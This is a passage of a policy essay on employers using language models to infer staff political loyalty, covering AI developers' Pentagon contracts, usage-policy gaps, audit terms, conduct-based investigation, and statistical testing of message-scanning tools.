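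Developers cannot always see how customers use their models. According to TechRadar, OpenAI employees revealed that the Pentagon had used the company's models when OpenAI's own terms still barred military use. The Pentagon got them through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which had different terms. OpenAI accepts in its Principles for National Security Partnerships that it may have a limited view of what customers do on classified networks.

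Developers may not be able to see how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Lee and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B partly because it runs on a local computer. Its developer, Meta, therefore has no record of the prompts and no account to suspend. Llama-3.1-8B is a weak model, but an employer could download a stronger one.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department and was the first AI lab to work on classified military networks. When the two negotiated a wider deployment in early 2026, Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use it for all lawful purposes. Gizmodo, citing Semafor, had already reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's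 limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement quoted by TechYes that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values." He reasoned that powerful AI can automatically assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life. This reasoning applies closely to loyalty inference.

The department may have objected less to the limit itself than to a supplier imposing it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the department, says that officials shared the company's commitment to preventing domestic surveillance. OpenAI makes a reasonable argument for the department's side in its principles, which say that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and not "a small group of private actors." Anthropic is unelected, but a company that declines a contract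 doesn't veto the government's decision, because the government can buy from someone else.

On February 27 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the designation could restrict federal contracting officers. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months.

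OpenAI then made its own agreement with the department. After criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first version "opportunistic and sloppy," and the company added a sentence that bars deliberate use of the system for domestic spying on "U.S. persons and nationals." The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. But the added sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws," which the digital rights group EFF considers a weak limit. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the contract refers to department policies that the government could later change. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders can't check much of this.

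Google signed a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon in April for "any lawful government purpose," according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon for ‘any lawful government purpose’*. Both sides agreed that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control," which may allow such surveillance if a person oversees it. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, drawing on a report in The Information, adds that Google cannot veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. Staff protests in 2018 had ended Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, but this time management did not give in, Fortune (2026) reported in May.

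None of these terms clearly prevents a department from screening its own staff. Civilian employees are US persons, but officials could describe a search of government accounts as internal security rather than domestic surveillance. OpenAI's principles, which the company says also cover its existing work for the department, are better on this point because they rule out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people in order to disadvantage them, and retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights. But OpenAI lists both under mass surveillance by a government of people within its jurisdiction, so officials may still be able to avoid the prohibitions by calling the search internal security. The principles also apply only to national security and law enforcement. They would cover an intelligence service that searched its officers' messages, but the EPA would fall under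 the ordinary usage policy.

Anthropic's November policy still bans tracking people without consent, though the company may tailor the restrictions for a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate. PYMNTS reported that a US judge questioned the blacklisting, but those questions were not a ruling, and it is unclear whether the designation still stands. The episode suggests that a developer can refuse, but that refusing may be expensive and competitors will take the work on looser terms.

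### What to refuse and what to allow

Developers should refuse outright to help any employer, including a government agency, infer the political alignment or loyalty of identifiable employees or job applicants. The ban should cover attitudes to a leader or to the employer as well as to parties, since an employer can search for "anti-Musk language" without mentioning a party. It should still apply if the employer notifies staff, because they can rarely object without risk. It should also apply if a person reviews the results, because a reviewer can't settle whether someone is loyal.

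A ban this specific leaves most legitimate work alone:

| Request | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 10,000 named employees by hostility to the President | Refuse | It is loyalty inference by an employer |
| Write the software that would do the ranking | Refuse | The ranking could then run on another model |
| Infer the party of 500 volunteers who agreed to a study | Allow | They consented, and nobody in the study controls their jobs |
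| Compare labels for matched messages in two dialects | Allow | It tests the model and judges no real person |
| Find who sent a particular secret file to a competitor | Allow | It is a conduct-based investigation |
| Label the stance of one unnamed message towards a rule | Allow, but watch for bulk use | It looks the same in research and in screening |

Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that developers block the profiling of social media users in public apps but keep controlled access for verified research. A developer could ask these researchers for an ethics approval and a description of how they obtained consent, both of which an employer would find hard to provide for a secret search.

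### Contract terms and audits

A developer that wants its ban to hold needs contract terms that close the gaps described above.

| Contract term | The gap it would close |
|---|---|
| Name political opinions and loyalty, and include ordinary text | Anthropic names political opinions only for biometric data |
| State the ban without tying it to current law or policy | A government customer may be able to change the policy |
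| Make cloud resellers impose the same ban | The Pentagon reached OpenAI's models through Azure |
| Require the developer's written approval to loosen safety filters | Google reportedly has to help adjust its filters on request |
| Keep a log of every instruction run over staff messages | Single requests look like research |
| Tell affected employees which model the employer used | They can't otherwise complain to the developer |

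The log is the most useful of these if someone independent reads it. An auditor could begin with the instructions alone, which would usually reveal the purpose without exposing thousands of private messages to another reader. If an instruction was only to label messages by their stance on a rule, the auditor would also need to see what the customer did with the labels, especially whether it added them up for each person. The contract should therefore give the auditor access to the customer's software as well as the developer's records.

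Auditors should also test how often the developer detects misuse. They could open ordinary business accounts, run 50 fake loyalty screenings on invented messages, and count how many the developer noticed. If it noticed ten, its sensitivity to this kind of misuse would be 20%. The public would learn far more from that figure than from additional policy text, and repeating the test after each new model would show whether enforcement was improving.

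Classified systems need auditors with security clearance. OpenAI's principles provide for government oversight officials to monitor high-risk uses, with audit logs and software that detects misuse where the risk warrants them. This is sensible if the officials are independent of whoever ordered the screening. An inspector general who can be removed by the administration that ordered it is a weaker check than one who also reports to Congress.

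Contract terms do little to restrain an employer that has downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer can't inspect the employer's computers. A license that bans political screening would at least let a whistleblower cite a violation, but preventing the screening depends on the law or the employer's own rules.

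## What employers should refuse and require

Suppose a supplier offers an environmental agency a tool that labels every staff email and chat by the writer's attitude to the administration. Someone has leaked a draft rule on solvents to a newspaper, and the supplier suggests that the leaker is probably among the most hostile staff.

### Start with the act

The managers can decide whether to accept the offer by answering five questions in order:

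1. What act do they need to prevent or investigate? Leaking a draft is an act. "Disloyalty" isn't, and "resistance" becomes one only when somebody says what the resisters would do. Managers who can't name an act should turn the tool down.
2. Would a conduct-based investigation find the act without reading anyone's opinions? For a leak, it would start with records of who opened, printed or copied the draft.
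3. If those records aren't enough, can an investigator limit a search of messages to particular people, dates and subjects? If so, the search should go no further.
4. If not, does the act consist of sending a message? A threat does, so software can look for threats without inferring anyone's attitude. Theft and sabotage don't, and managers shouldn't scan everyone's messages for people who might commit them.
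5. Has the tool passed a test on the agency's own messages, and can the agency protect staff against misuse? Scanning should wait until both answers are yes.

Suppose the records show that 40 of the agency's 10,000 employees opened the draft before the newspaper published it. An investigator can interview all 40. The supplier's tool might flag 2,000 critics of the administration, and if critics were no more likely than anyone else to have opened the draft, only about eight of them would be among the 40. The tool would also miss a leaker who sold the draft and never mentioned politics.

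The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends a similar approach. *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* gives the example of a recruitment agency that suspects its staff of passing secrets to a competitor and uses itemized call records to narrow down the suspects before it monitors anything else. *Data protection and monitoring workers* describes an employer that begins taking webcam pictures after finding that a few remote workers started later than they had recorded. The ICO considers this probably unlawful, because the employer could have compared timesheets with login times and asked about the differences.

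The same questions give different answers for other problems:

| Managers' worry | Act to look for | Where to look first | Scan everyone's messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone leaked a draft | Copying or sending it | Download and printing records | No |
| Staff are stalling a rule | Missing deadlines, skipping required tests | Schedules and laboratory records | No |
| Staff are receiving threats | Sending a threat | Reports from the recipients | Possibly |
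| Someone is harassing a colleague | Sending abusive messages | The messages named in the complaint | Possibly |
| Public records are missing | Deleting or failing to file them | The records system | Only to file them |
| "People here are against us" | None | Nowhere | No |

A conduct-based investigation can fail. For example, the agency may never identify a leaker who photographed a screen at someone else's desk. Searching for hostile opinions would still be a poor substitute, because a list of critics would hardly reduce the number of suspects.

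### What to refuse

Employers should refuse to buy or produce political or loyalty scores for individuals. They can't check whether someone is loyal, and even a correct guess at someone's politics wouldn't show what that person will do at work. In the chapter *Collection of personal data* of its 1997 code of practice, the International Labour Organization similarly advises employers not to collect data on workers' political beliefs unless the data are directly relevant to an employment decision and national law allows it. A political party hiring a campaign manager might qualify for this exception, but it could ask applicants about their politics instead of scoring them.

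Employers should refuse to search messages for criticism of a leader, whether that leader is a president or a chief executive. Such searches would flag press officers who quote critics, scientists whose job is to find fault with a rule, and employees who report wrongdoing. An agency can still search for threats against the President, but it should search for threats against anyone, because a threat to a junior chemist also matters.

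American security officials have published similar advice. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) urges federal agencies that handle classified information to avoid acquiring or keeping information that relates solely to constitutionally protected activities such as speech. It also notes that many agencies teach their staff not to use insider threat programs for political purposes or to retaliate against whistleblowers. The Task Force published the guide through the office that Tulsi Gabbard later led. If her team did plan to search intelligence officers' messages for opponents of the administration, the plan went against that office's own advice.

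Employers should also refuse to reuse security logs to judge loyalty. This is the easiest abuse because the data already exist. On classified networks, the Task Force expects agencies to be able to capture keystrokes, screens and the full content of emails and chats, so little except a rule prevents a political search of those records. The ILO code, in *General principles*, advises against using data from computer security measures to control workers' behavior. It also warns that data can be misinterpreted in a new context. For example, a log showing that a chemist opened 30 files on solvents at midnight might help explain a data breach, but it isn't evidence of the chemist's opinion of the President.

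No employer should dismiss, transfer or pass over anyone because of a flag. The ILO code rules out decisions based solely on automated processing, but a manager can get around that by reading the flag and agreeing with it. A stricter rule is to remove the flag and the score from the file and ask whether the remaining evidence would justify the decision. The abusive messages in a harassment case often would, but the only evidence left in a loyalty case might be a joke about the President.

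### What to require of legitimate monitoring

Employers sometimes need to examine messages to investigate leaks, threats or harassment, or to keep records that the law requires. They should meet these conditions first:

| Condition | What the employer should do | Similar published advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | Name the act and the person who approved the search | The ICO rules out monitoring "just in case" |
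| Notice to staff | Explain what the software looks for and what follows a flag | The ILO wants advance notice of reasons, methods and data |
| Narrow data | Check who wrote to whom before reading any content, and exclude messages to union representatives | The ICO suggests both |
| Limited retention | Delete unconfirmed flags after a fixed time, such as 30 days | The Task Force suggests fixed periods for sensitive data not linked to a threat |
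| Log of searches | Record every search, who ran it and why | The Task Force describes programs that check on their own analysts |
| Independent reviewer | Give the log to an outsider who can stop a search | The Task Force recommends reviewers from outside the program |
| Access to the evidence | Show the employee the whole conversation and the software's instructions | The ICO wants workers to be able to see the results |
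| Appeal | Let someone uninvolved decide, by a deadline, before any penalty | The ICO wants workers to be able to challenge the results |

Giving notice of monitoring can defeat an investigation, since a thief who knows about the monitoring will stop or hide the evidence. The ICO therefore accepts secret monitoring in exceptional cases. Senior managers must have grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct, and should target the monitoring strictly and end it as soon as possible. The ILO code, in *Storage of personal data*, also allows secret monitoring on reasonable suspicion of serious wrongdoing, or where national law permits it. Disliking the administration is neither a crime nor misconduct, so the exception for suspected wrongdoing does not permit a secret search for critics.

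The advice conflicts most over what to tell staff. American agencies must have employees with security clearances sign an agreement acknowledging monitoring, and must display a warning on their networks. But the Task Force also advises agencies to classify their monitoring plans and to tell hardly anyone how the alerts work. Secrecy makes sense for catching spies, who could avoid an alert they knew about, but it also means employees can't tell whether the software searches for copied files or for jokes about the President. If an employer has to keep its search terms secret from staff, the independent reviewer should see all of them.

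The Task Force also favors collecting far more data than the ILO or the ICO does. Its list of useful personnel records includes mental health records and equal opportunity complaints, so an analyst looking into an employee's unusual behavior might see that the employee had once complained of discrimination. The ILO would allow continuous monitoring only for health and safety or to protect property. Broad collection is easier to defend on a classified network, where one leak can do enormous damage, than at an agency that regulates solvents. But the Task Force notes that some agencies have extended this kind of monitoring to unclassified networks, which the national standards don't require.

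These documents also differ in how binding they are. The ICO explains what UK law requires, though it is reviewing some of its guidance after a 2025 change in the law. The ILO code isn't binding. The American guide includes the ability to capture message content in a minimum standard, but its advice against keeping information about protected speech is only a "best practice." An agency that ignored that advice might pass the Task Force's assessment, though it would still have to obey the Constitution and the Privacy Act.

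None of this advice deals in any detail with LLMs that read staff messages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. That is a different problem from an employer using AI to judge its staff.

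### How to test a supplier's claim

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supplier tests a threat detector on 500 threats and 500 harmless messages. It flags 450 of the threats and 10 of the harmless messages, so the supplier can truthfully advertise that 98% of its flags are correct. In a workplace where one message in 100,000 is a threat, the same detector would produce about 2,200 false flags for each real threat it found. An employer should therefore recalculate the share of correct flags (the positive predictive value) using the proportion of threats among its own messages, which it can estimate roughly from past complaints.

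For half the flags to be correct at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 111,000. If n harmless messages produce no false flags and errors are independent, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that a detector meets this rate, they would need roughly 333,000 harmless messages with no false flags, which is about as many as 170 people send in a year at 2,000 messages each.

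The messages should come from the workplace that would use the tool, and from people who have agreed to take part. The ICO warns that workers can rarely give free consent to their employer, so an outside body such as a university should recruit the volunteers and never tell the employer who refused. The outside body should also ask for consent from the people the volunteers wrote to, since the conversations include their words too. Messages sent before the test was announced are best, because nobody wrote them with the test in mind. People who make dark jokes at work may be less willing to volunteer, so the test will probably still underestimate the number of false flags.

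The writers should label their own messages, because they know whether they were joking or quoting someone. They need to label only the messages the software flags and a random sample of the rest of the 333,000. People who have really threatened someone may deny it, so the recipient and an investigator who has the whole conversation should label possible threats too. A sample of this size would contain only about three real threats, so to measure sensitivity, the testers would have to add confirmed threats from old complaints, with the recipients' permission.

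Testers should report error rates separately for speakers of different dialects and for different jobs. Volunteers can say which dialects they use, so testers don't have to guess from their names. Complaint handlers and press officers need their own figures because they often quote other people's angry words. If a tool wrongly flags 5% of one group's harmless messages and 7.5% of another's, testers need about 1,500 messages from each group to detect the difference reliably, and more if the same people keep triggering the same error. False threat flags should be much rarer than that, so testers should also compare the scores the software gives messages before applying its threshold.

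The employer should repeat the test after every change to the model, the instructions or the threshold. It should hide the test messages from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the software to pass. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates and to keep the old version running until the new one has passed.

Before the first test, the employer should also write down what would make it switch the tool off. A stopping rule for a threat detector might include any of these events:

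- Fewer than half the flags in a quarter turn out to be correct.
- The false-positive rate for one dialect or job is more than 1.25 times the rate for another.
- The tool misses two threats that staff report themselves.
- Anyone uses it to search for political views, even once.

The exact limits are debatable, but managers shouldn't choose them after seeing the results. The independent reviewer should apply the rule, since a manager who has paid for a detector has a reason to keep using it.

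A tool that claims to detect disloyalty can't pass this test, because nobody can supply reliable labels for who would sabotage a lawful order next year.

### Whether safeguards make the practice respectable

A serious objection to all these conditions is that they could legitimize something that ought to be banned. An employer with a written purpose, a search log and a successful dialect test can show the documents to a judge or a journalist while the software still reads everyone's chats. Safeguards can also weaken over time, for example if a 30-day retention limit becomes 90 days. A dialect test might even help a supplier build a loyalty detector that wrongly accuses every group at the same rate. Once an employer has installed an LLM to look for harassment, a manager can make it look for critics by changing a sentence in its instructions.

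Italy's data protection authority recently warned a start-up that its product probably broke the law. The product was a plug-in that used AI to estimate employees' psychological stress, and employers could request an aggregated report on the staff who had used it. According to Mondaq's *Analysis of work related stress using AI*, the authority considered that employers may not have access to information about employees' emotional well-being at work for any purpose, including prevention. It relied partly on an article of Italy's privacy code that incorporates a 1970 ban on investigating workers' political, religious or union opinions. The authority objected even though preventing stress is a much kinder purpose than finding opponents, and an aggregated report is less intrusive than a score for each person.

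In August 2026 the British government was seeking views on a rule that could make employers consult staff before introducing surveillance tools, according to TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees*. The question was still open in December, when Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, described growing fears that employers were too ready to mine workers' personal information. Consultation could improve a plan to scan for threats. But unless staff have a veto, an employer could hear their objections to a loyalty score and introduce it anyway.

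The objection is right about loyalty inference, which employers should refuse whatever safeguards come with it. The ICO similarly warns that writing excessive monitoring into a policy doesn't make it lawful. But the objection goes too far if it covers all monitoring. An employee who receives abuse on Teams needs somebody to read the messages, and a ban on reading them would protect the abuser. Safeguards also help enforce a ban on loyalty inference, because without a log of searches it would be very hard to prove that a manager had looked for critics.

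Safeguards don't remove the danger that a later manager will redirect the software. The surest protection is never to install it. An employer that investigates harassment when someone complains, and doesn't scan everyone's messages, will miss some abuse that nobody reports. But a new manager who wants to find critics would first have to buy and install a system, which is harder to do unnoticed than rewriting an instruction. For most employers, not installing the software is probably the better choice, even if a threat or harassment detector could pass the test.
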